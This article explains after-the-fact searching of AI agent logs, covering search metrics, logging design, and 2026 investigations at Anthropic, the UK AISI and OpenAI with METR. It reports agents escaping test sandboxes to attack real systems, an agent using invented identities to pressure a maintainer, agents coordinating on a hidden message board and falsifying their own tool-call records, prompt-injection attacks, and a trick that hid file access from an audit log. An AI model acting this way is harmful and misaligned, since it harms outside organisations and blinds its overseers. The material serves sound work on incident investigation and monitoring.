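# Searching the logs of AI agents: after-the-fact review and incident investigation

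## What are agent logs, and why search them afterwards?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, editing code and sending requests to other computers. An agent log is the written record of that work. People search these logs afterwards to learn what an agent did, whether it opened a file it should have left alone, or whether something similar had happened before. The logs are often the only way to find out, because an agent can take thousands of steps with nobody watching. In 2026 the developer Anthropic searched its own logs and found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model.

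According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot mostly carries out a user's specific requests, while an agent runs in a loop and decides for itself how to reach its goal. It does this with the help of tools, which are outside functions such as a web browser or a program that executes code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works. At each step the model writes text, often beginning with its reasoning (its chain of thought), and this text usually triggers a tool call. The result, or an error message, goes back to the model for the next step, until the agent stops or reaches a limit. Some runs take a handful of steps and others take thousands, occasionally with several sub-agents working in parallel.

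A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool, together with its arguments (such as which file to read or which command to run) and its result. A record is one entry in a log, usually one tool call with its time, session and a few other fields. A transcript is the full ordered record of one run, including the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and the results. Anthropic notes that "trace" and "trajectory" are other names for a transcript. A log store is a lasting, searchable collection of an organisation's records or transcripts. It is sometimes called "persistent recall", but "recall" has a precise and quite different meaning in the study of search.

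*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging software fixes the fields, such as those for the model's name and the link between a step and the step that started it, but the messages and retrieved texts inside those fields can contain anything. A transcript also doesn't prove what happened. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

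### A log of eight records

An invented log illustrates the terms. An agent works on a software project where the file config/prod.env holds the live system's settings, including passwords. The log contains eight records from three sessions.

| Session | Record | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | reads config/prod.env |
| 1 | r2 | runs the tests |
| 1 | r3 | runs deploy.py, which opens config/prod.env internally |
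| 2 | r4 | runs "cat config/*.env" |
| 2 | r5 | reads docs/credentials-plan.md |
| 2 | r6 | sends data to an outside address |
| 3 | r7 | copies config/prod.env to tmp/a.txt |
| 3 | r8 | reads tmp/a.txt |

The command in r4 uses "cat" to print every file in the config folder whose name ends in ".env". The asterisk stands for any name.

Now suppose the passwords leak. The owner of the project will want to know which actions touched the contents of config/prod.env. The answer is r1, r3, r4, r7 and r8. The agent reads the file in r1, runs a script that opens it in r3, and prints it along with neighbouring files in r4. In r7 it copies the file, and in r8 it reads the copy, which has a different name but the same contents. The tests in r2 and the planning document in r5 don't involve the file. r6 is also excluded, because nothing in the record links the data it sends out to the file. An investigator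 would still want to know what those data were, since the agent sent them two records after printing the file.

### Looking back and watching live

A check on an agent can run before an action takes effect or after it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to probe or escape its test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Review after the fact cannot block an action, because by then the agent may already have read a file or sent data out.

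Live monitoring and after-the-fact review share many techniques. Dubois and colleagues point out that a scanner, an automated check that uses text patterns or a language model, can run in real time or on stored logs. But a live monitor has to assess each step from what has happened so far, while a reviewer can see the whole run. A reviewer can also flag much more, because a false alarm in review takes a few minutes to read, whereas one that ends a live task destroys work.

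The stronger reason for keeping and searching logs is that a live monitor catches only what somebody thought to look for at the time. The question about config/prod.env arises when the passwords leak, perhaps months after the sessions ended, and nobody would have had a reason to set a monitor to check for it during those sessions. The drawback of searching afterwards is delay. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a late-July review of incidents dating back as far as April, and acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped to surface the problem sooner.

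### Three uses and what they need

Investigators often start from an incident they already know about and want to find out which sessions, files and outside systems were involved. If they miss a record, a password may go unchanged or a victim may not be warned. Security standards for ordinary computer systems have long provided for this work. CSF Tools' *03.03.06* reproduces a requirement from the US standards body NIST that log tools support "after-the-fact investigations of incidents" and preserve the original content and time order of the records.

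Incidents that nobody has noticed are harder to find, since the searcher has no file name, date or complaint to start from. Even the victims may not know. Of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's July review, the two that the company could reach had not detected the intrusion. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of an analysis sets its burden of proof, and give the example of searching for cases in which a coding agent deleted a database. Such cases are rare, so a person can check every alarm by hand and discard the false ones with little effort, but a deletion that the search misses stays hidden. They conclude that the searcher should keep false negatives, the missed cases, as few as possible. An analyst who wants to know which of an agent's habits go with success or failure instead needs a well-calibrated classifier, since errors in either direction will bias the result.

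Routine audit is the regular inspection of logs without any particular suspicion. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, part of the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, tells organisations to review their audit records at a set frequency for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report what they find, and adjust how much they review when the risk changes.

Reviewers can do much of this work on a sample, since nobody can read every transcript in a large collection. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing some transcripts at random, mixing short runs with long ones, and deliberately including runs that hit a limit or finished in suspiciously few steps. If a rare category matters, they advise sampling it at a higher rate than its share of the collection.

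A random sample of sessions can show roughly how often a recurring problem happens, but it will probably miss a one-off incident. If an agent skips a required confirmation in 2% of 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of those sessions, which is enough to make a rough estimate of the rate and see what goes wrong. If the agent deleted a database in one of the 100,000 sessions, the same sample has a 1 in 200 chance of including that session, so finding no deletion in the sample is almost no evidence that none happened. An auditor who must look for "unusual activity", in FedRAMP's phrase, is partly looking for incidents nobody knows about yet, and sampling is a poor way to find them. Before July 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated after-the-fact reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

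### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge define precision as the fraction of retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the fraction of relevant items that the search retrieved.

Precision = relevant records found ÷ all records found

Recall = relevant records found ÷ all relevant records

If a search of the eight-record log returns r1, r5 and r7, two of its three results are relevant, so its precision is 2/3. It has found two of the five relevant records, so its recall is 2/5. A search that returned all eight records would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/8.

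Here, a result is relevant if it helps answer the investigator's question, not merely if it matches the words in the query. The Cambridge slides give the example of a sentence about a speech whose "heart" was an "attack" on the wine lobby. The sentence closely matches the words in a query about red wine and heart attacks but doesn't help anyone who wants to know about them.

Accuracy, the share of all records that the search sorts correctly, is a poor measure because normally more than 99.9% of the items in a collection are irrelevant to a given query, as the information-retrieval textbook that Stanford's language-processing group publishes online explains. In a log of a million records with five relevant ones, a program that returns nothing sorts 999,995 records correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9995% even though its recall is zero.

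Precision and recall trade off against each other, since returning everything gives a recall of 1 but generally low precision. Which one matters more depends on the searcher. In the textbook's comparison, people browsing the web want a first page full of good results and don't need to see every relevant page, whereas paralegals and intelligence analysts want the highest recall they can get and will tolerate many irrelevant results. An investigator tracing the extent of an incident also needs high recall more than high precision.

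Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F measure. Its balanced form is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning everything scores 0.02%, while a simple average would give about 50%. The F measure is still a poor guide for incident work, because it can rise when precision improves even if the search misses just as many relevant records.

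Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A person can measure precision by reading the results and counting the relevant ones, but measuring recall requires knowing how many relevant records exist, including those nobody has found. Some of these may lie outside the search scope, the set of records or transcripts that the search covered, so even a search that finds every relevant record within its scope will miss them. Anthropic's first scan in July 2026 left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

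### Why a good list of results proves no absence

Most people know search as a ranked list with the best matches at the top. The usual measure of such a list is precision at k, the share of the first k results (say, the first ten) that are relevant. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* lists as one advantage of this measure that it requires no estimate of how many relevant items exist. For an investigator this is a drawback, because the score doesn't show how many relevant items the list missed.

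A search can find something relevant and still miss most of what is relevant. *AstroGenesis* (2026) describes a system that searches astrophysics papers and shows the user five per question. At least one of the five was relevant for 79.2% of questions, but recall at five, the share of all relevant papers that appeared among the five, was only 0.347. Questions with more than five relevant papers don't account for most of the shortfall. Many of the missing papers were ranked well below fifth, and recall rose to 0.497 at ten papers, 0.787 at fifty and 0.868 at a hundred.

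Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, studied material closer to agent logs: stored page visits from past runs of web agents. For each question, they marked the visits whose text contained the answer. Standard retrieval methods put about 40% of those visits in their top ten results, compared with about 1% for a random pick, so they left out most of the relevant visits despite doing far better than chance. The 40% figure does not carry over directly to searching for an incident, because the questions were factual and an automatic screen decided which visits counted as relevant.

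A search that returns only the ten top-ranked records may be enough for someone who wants an answer, since one good record can provide it. An investigator can likewise show that an agent read a file with a single record, but to show that no agent ever did, they need grounds for believing both that the log store contains no such record and that the logging would have captured the action if it had happened. A top-ten search returns ten records whether the store holds fifty relevant ones or none, and even if all ten are irrelevant, the eleventh could be relevant.

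In the eight-record log, a list of just r1 and r7 would have perfect precision and would be enough to answer correctly whether any agent had read config/prod.env. But it would leave out all of session 2, in which the agent printed the file and, two records later, sent data to an outside address.

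## What happened when laboratories searched their own logs in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. Anthropic knew of no such incident among its own models, but two days later it began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. It was looking for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off.

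Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day, Thursday 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it had been using, and began contacting the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It published its findings on 30 July.

The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. When Claude came across real systems, it attacked them to try to get the flag.

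The incidents occurred in six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

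Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a small random sample would probably have missed them all. The six runs were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. People could not have read the whole collection in two days, and Anthropic had an AI agent do most of the searching.

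### The transcripts that the July search missed

Anthropic had meanwhile begun discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed, in which Claude had also had internet access. A scan of this set revealed a fourth incident. In January 2026, about three months before the earliest incident already known, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during another exercise from the same partner, after trying and failing to abort its task.

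In the introduction to its September assessment, Anthropic explains that it relied on an "agentic search" because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The term usually means that an AI agent decides where to look and what to search for, rather than a fixed program working through every file on a list. In the introduction, Anthropic doesn't give the size of the missed set, the agent's instructions or the reason the agent missed the set. It also doesn't say whether anyone had compared the agent's selection with an independent list of evaluation runs.

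These details matter because the remedy depends on the fault. If the agent looked in the right place but failed to recognise the transcripts as relevant, better instructions or a second pass might have been enough. If it never looked in the place that held them, reading more carefully would not have helped. In both cases the error was in the scope of the search, not in anyone's judgement of the January transcript, which was not among those that Anthropic reviewed.

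The way Anthropic defined the scope of its search may have contributed. In its first account, in July, it described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". The September version refers more carefully to transcripts in which Anthropic "believed" that Claude could have done so. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which machines had a connection, and a list based on such beliefs can easily leave out those same machines. Readers of the July account could not tell that the list was incomplete.

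In its next search, Anthropic looked for evidence of internet access in the transcripts themselves. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They also included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, logs of subagents, and runs from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

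Anthropic scanned its transcripts in two stages. The first used less compute and checked every transcript for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, just under 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity. That wording does not rule out milder ones, and Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts.

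### A network alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned of its incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's update.

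The evaluation consisted of 122 runs, in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. AISI reviewed all the runs over the following hours and days, using automated scanners and expert manual analysis. It catalogued 19 actions that agents took outside the bounds of the test, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, therefore contained at least one such action.

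Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get its code accepted, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. The technical report, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and adds that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge".

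AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so a scan for web addresses, like the first stage of Anthropic's, would have flagged ordinary runs along with the harmful ones. Reviewers had to judge what each agent had done with its connection, and they could do this for every run because there were only 122. Some runs also affected later ones. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used those accounts. Someone reading only one of the later transcripts would have had trouble explaining where the accounts came from.

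The alert was partly luck. AISI acknowledges that it came from general security monitoring, since nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran. The route one agent chose for its traffic triggered the alert, and only a review of the full set of transcripts established what else had happened.

When AISI published its report, it was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. In October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

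### METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face

The investigators who went to OpenAI already knew that there had been an attack, but they had difficulty finding all the agents that had taken part. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

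OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

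METR's investigators could request datasets from OpenAI but could not search its systems. They received unredacted transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Most transcripts appeared to be missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset during the runs. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the internal research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work.

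OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, to select the first roughly 285 transcripts that METR received. About 80 came initially, and some 200 more after METR asked for broader data. METR tested how complete the selection was by comparing it with a copy of the message board, a separate record of the same events. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and traced three of those 15 to the agents that had written them. OpenAI later raised this to six with a more detailed search, and its larger check indicated that the selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

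For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, looking only for the message board's location in the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Any agent that used the board would almost certainly have that location in its transcript. The search returned 1,196 transcripts. METR added the earlier ones and, allowing for overlap, reached a total of about 1,300. When METR repeated its test with another 100 messages, it traced 93 to the exact tool call that had written them, attributed six more to an agent in the set, and could not attribute the last one.

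The extra transcripts also changed what METR found. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. An earlier automated sweep for deception had missed them.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so nobody could have read all the material in six days. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole collection 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. The model listed the passages it considered most relevant, explained each one and rated its importance from one to five. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest and wrote up their conclusions, and the investigators spot-checked what they could. One of the searches was for agents that had tried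 to warn a human about what was going on. It found three to six that had considered doing so, but none that had done it.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the investigators did not have time to read all of it, and it expects that errors remain. It also says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

OpenAI set the period under review, which METR gives as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had disclosed in a conference presentation that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both matters were outside the scope of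 METR's investigation, as was the question of whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents.

METR's review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the inquiry's key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

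### What started each search, and what outsiders added

| Search | What started it | Who set the scope | How long the activity had gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest incident |
| Anthropic, August | Assembling transcripts for METR | Anthropic | At least six months |
| AISI, July | An alert on network traffic | AISI | About three days |
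| METR at OpenAI, July and August | An agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with METR | OpenAI had already disclosed the attack |

None of these searches began because a routine review of transcripts had found something. Anthropic began its July review only after a competitor had announced a similar incident, although the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since April at the latest. Anthropic calls the review proactive, and it is true that no victim prompted it.

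The network alert probably explains much of the difference between three days at AISI and three months at Anthropic. A network monitor can raise an alert without anyone deciding to search the transcripts. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. That check should have been easier for Anthropic than for AISI, because Anthropic's test environments were supposed to have no internet access, so any outside traffic would have signaled a problem.

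Anthropic's quick search in July allowed it to start warning the affected organisations four days after the review began. They would have waited much longer if Anthropic had first assembled 481 million transcripts. But the quick search missed the January incident, and the organisations affected by it could not be warned sooner because nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August at the earliest.

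METR helped make these searches more complete mainly by requesting data. Anthropic found its missed set itself, because it had to put together a collection for somebody else. At OpenAI, METR's comparison with the message board showed how much was missing, and OpenAI then produced a set about four times as large. Both companies might eventually have filled these gaps without METR, and two cases are not many to generalise from.

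These cases also come from searches that found something, and such cases attract the most attention. By contrast, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the four known incidents, so METR can look for incidents that Anthropic's own searches may have missed.

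## What must be recorded for later questions to be answerable?

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI could search for what their agents had done because their test systems had kept transcripts. Many organisations that use agents keep no such records. Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its own developers an AI agent that could run commands and edit files on their laptops, then realised it had no record of what the agent did. *13 million tool calls*, by Wieger van der Meulen of Elastic's security team, describes the collector the company built to record this. Elastic Security Labs published the article on 11 August 2026. The figures are Elastic's own, and the company sells the data store that holds the records, but Van der Meulen is fairly open about what the collector misses.

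### One collector, step by step

The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Cursor has hooks, which start an outside program at fixed points in the agent's work, such as before a command or after a file edit, and pass that program a description of the event. Elastic attached one script of about 280 lines to 13 kinds of event.

Suppose the agent is about to run a project's tests. Cursor pauses the command and starts the script. The script immediately returns "allow", then picks out the fields it needs and adds one line to that day's log file on the laptop. Elastic Agent, which is a data collector and not an AI agent, watches the file and sends each new line to the central store, where it becomes a searchable record.

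Elastic's sample record comes from a test command and gives the time, the user, the machine, the model, the session, the kind of event, the tool and the full command. The fields for outcome and duration are empty because the hook fired before the command ran. The record shows what the agent was about to do, but an investigator needs a later record to know whether the command finished.

In the first two months after the rollout in May, the store took in over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of separate tool calls is probably much lower, because a single shell command can trigger one hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a general one for any completed tool call. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised Elastic's team.

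The main lesson was that records are easier to query when the important fields are at the top level. The first version of the script stored the user's identity and the whole raw description from Cursor. The data were complete but nested up to three levels deep, in positions that varied with the kind of event. For example, the command was under "raw.command" for one kind and "raw.tool_input.command" for another. Elastic rewrote the script to copy the tool name, command, file path and outside server to the top level of every record. It also kept the raw description, so the script captured new fields as soon as Cursor introduced them.

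Elastic describes how this fault made dashboards miserable to build. It also lowers recall in an investigation, because a query that searches only one of the two places misses every command stored in the other, and the investigator can't tell from the results that any are missing.

### Inside the agent, at the boundary, or in the operating system

Cursor's hooks record activity from inside the agent's software. An organisation can also record requests as they leave for outside tools and networks, or record activity in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

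| Place | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | The tool, its arguments and the session, and sometimes the prompt and reasoning | What a script does once it has started |
| Tool or network boundary | Requests to outside services and their replies | Local file reads, and the contents of traffic it cannot decrypt |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including by scripts | The purpose of an action, and anything that happens on another computer |

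In the eight-record log, r3 shows only that the agent ran deploy.py. The script opened config/prod.env, but the agent never named that file, so a hook had nothing to record. A monitor in the operating system would have recorded the script opening it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that an agent can escape logging inside its framework with a single shell command. However, Elastic notes that security software on a laptop, which also works at the operating-system level, cannot tell an agent's command from the developer's, since both run under the developer's account.

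AgentSight records both the decrypted messages between an agent and its model and the programs, files and connections that follow. It does this with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of an operating system. It then matches the messages to the actions by checking which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether the same file name or address appears in both. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole chain and condensed 521 events to 37. Across three tasks it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at most, although Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times.

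The chain of processes is the most reliable of the three clues, because a time window can pair the wrong events when an agent does several things at once. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example. A user asks for a summary of report.txt, and the file disappears. The record shows that the agent started a shell, which started the program that deleted the file. It also contains the user's request, so a reader can see that the task gave the agent no reason to delete the file.

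Investigators can also use a boundary record to check the agent's own record. *How Observability Works*, documentation from the data-streaming software vendor Redpanda, describes a gateway between agents and their tools that can record a tool call the agent's own software has already recorded. Comparing the two could expose falsified tool calls like those METR found at OpenAI, since an agent that can alter its own transcript may have no way to alter the gateway's record.

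Most of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues compared work inside the agent's software, and only a few combine the rich detail available there with observation from outside. They also found that logs include reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs, outputs and timing.

### Traces and spans

Many of these tools use the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, which records one piece of work, such as a call to a model or a tool, with its start and end times. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. Each span includes the identifiers of its trace and its parent span, so a program can rebuild the order and nesting of the work. In Redpanda's example, one agent run of 6.65 seconds contains a model call of 4.1 seconds, a tool call of 0.4 seconds and a second model call of 2.1 seconds. A conversation with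 several requests produces several traces, which share a conversation identifier. Anthropic uses "trace" more broadly, to mean a whole transcript.

Some agents export this kind of data themselves, without hooks. *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026) describes how Elastic's security team collects the activity of two Anthropic agents this way.

A shared log format doesn't determine how much gets recorded. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the name of the operation and recommends the name of the tool, but the arguments and result are recorded only if someone turns them on. It also advises software makers not to capture prompts and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. An organisation that never changed these defaults might learn that an agent called a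 file-reading tool at 14:02, but not which file it read. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, where the defaults may change. Redpanda, by contrast, records everything by default and advises customers with sensitive traffic to switch to recording only metadata.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has terms for this difference. An action is covered if it appears in the log, and recoverable if enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that are in the log, and fidelity is the share of required fields that remain for each recorded action. Suppose an investigator needs the time, session, tool, arguments and result for each of the eight records in the example. A log with only the first three fields has a coverage of 8/8 but a fidelity of 3/5. It lists every action, but the investigator still can't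 use it to answer the question about config/prod.env.

### What investigators need to explain an incident

To find out why something happened, an investigator needs much more than a list of actions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They use these groups to work out what information an investigator would need to tell the causes apart.

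One proposal starts with activity logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, outside text such as web pages, and the model's reasoning and actions, all recorded with times and identifiers. It includes the same logs for the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools. If the scaffolding cuts off an error message, the agent may fail to fix a bug because it never saw the full message, and a log of the model alone would make this look like the model's mistake.

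The second kind of information is documentation of the system and access to it. An investigator needs a record of the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, settings such as the degree of randomness, and recent changes. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to be able to give investigators the same version to run again. METR's investigators could not rerun the model that OpenAI had deactivated.

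Third, the investigator needs to know which tool and version the agent used, what it could do with the tool, how it obtained access, and what state the tool was in before and after use. Activity logs contain much of this, but not all. For example, Ezell and colleagues describe a browser agent whose log may consist of snapshots of the current session, which don't show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

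They distinguish between information that belongs in an incident report and information that a developer should keep and give to investigators on request. For example, a report might include a redacted activity log while the developer keeps the complete one.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate their framework with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public accounts show that Copilot's filters failed to stop the attack. They don't show whether Copilot treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Even the reasoning might not settle the question, because Ezell and colleagues acknowledge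 that a chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action.

### Recording only metadata

Elastic's collector logs the command line, the file path and the tool name, but leaves out file contents, prompts and the model's responses. Leaving these out made the rollout easier, because the company could tell its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, describe an attack that is hard to recognise from the log. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues in a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by reading the developer's cloud credentials, sending them to an outside address and deleting the project's history. The log contains only a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

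A metadata log would still be valuable in this case. If the agent used ordinary commands, the log would show that it read the credentials file, and perhaps the outside address, so the developer would know to replace the credentials. But the log would not contain the hidden instructions. The investigator might never find out that the issue was the source, and other agents could go on reading it. A record of actions is largely enough to find the extent of the damage but not the cause, so Elastic is only partly right to argue that actions are what an incident responder ultimately needs. Elastic says it built the collector partly to know whether a command came from a model that a "poisoned README" may have steered. Its log can show that an agent issued the command and which files it had opened, but not the instructions in those files.

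OpenTelemetry's conventions include an option to store content separately, under its own access rules, and put only a reference to it in the span. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) ask for a reference and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) for every object that an agent works on. If the log held a hash for each file read, r8 would have the same hash as config/prod.env. The investigator would then know that tmp/a.txt was a copy of that file, even though the log contained no passwords.

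### Gaps that nobody notices

Missing records are harder to notice than a field that is missing from every record, and Elastic's collector can lose records in several ways.

Cursor lets an action go ahead if the hook fails, unless the administrator chooses otherwise. Elastic kept this default and wrote its script to return "allow" before writing to disk. A fault in the collector can therefore lose a log entry but never delays an engineer. Elastic chose this design because developers uninstall tools that slow them down. For an agent in a dangerous test, it would make more sense to block each action until it has been recorded. Changing Cursor's setting would not be enough, because Elastic's script would already have returned "allow" by the time the write failed. The script would also have to be changed to write the record before returning "allow".

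Other gaps came from installation. Cursor reads its list of hooks only when it starts, so after the rollout Elastic's management software showed success on every machine while no records arrived. Elastic now prompts users to restart Cursor. Cursor also splits a script's file path at any space, so a script in a folder such as "Application Support" never runs and produces no error. On Linux machines, Elastic distributes the hooks through its company Cursor account, so an employee who logs in with a personal account leaves no records. Developers with administrator rights can also remove the hooks.

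Elastic checks for missing records by comparing the log with an independent list of machines that have the agent installed. If a machine is active but sends no events, something is wrong. This catches a machine that has stopped logging entirely, but not one that drops one line in a thousand. Nian and colleagues point out that when a step is missing from a log, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the step never happened or happened without being logged. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, though they treat the problem as open. Elastic's paired hooks, which run before and after each command, help a little. A "before" record with no matching "after" record suggests a lost record or a crash, but if the hook script fails both times, the log has no record of the command.

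### File access missing from Microsoft's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing a feature for the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened one. He found that he could cause this at will by asking Copilot not to link to the file it summarised. The log entry then listed no file, although it named the file when he asked for a summary without that instruction. An employee leaving for a competitor could have used this to hide which documents they had read.

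Korman reported the fault to Microsoft and described it in August in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. By his account, Copilot's behaviour changed within a week of his report, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and for that reason declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

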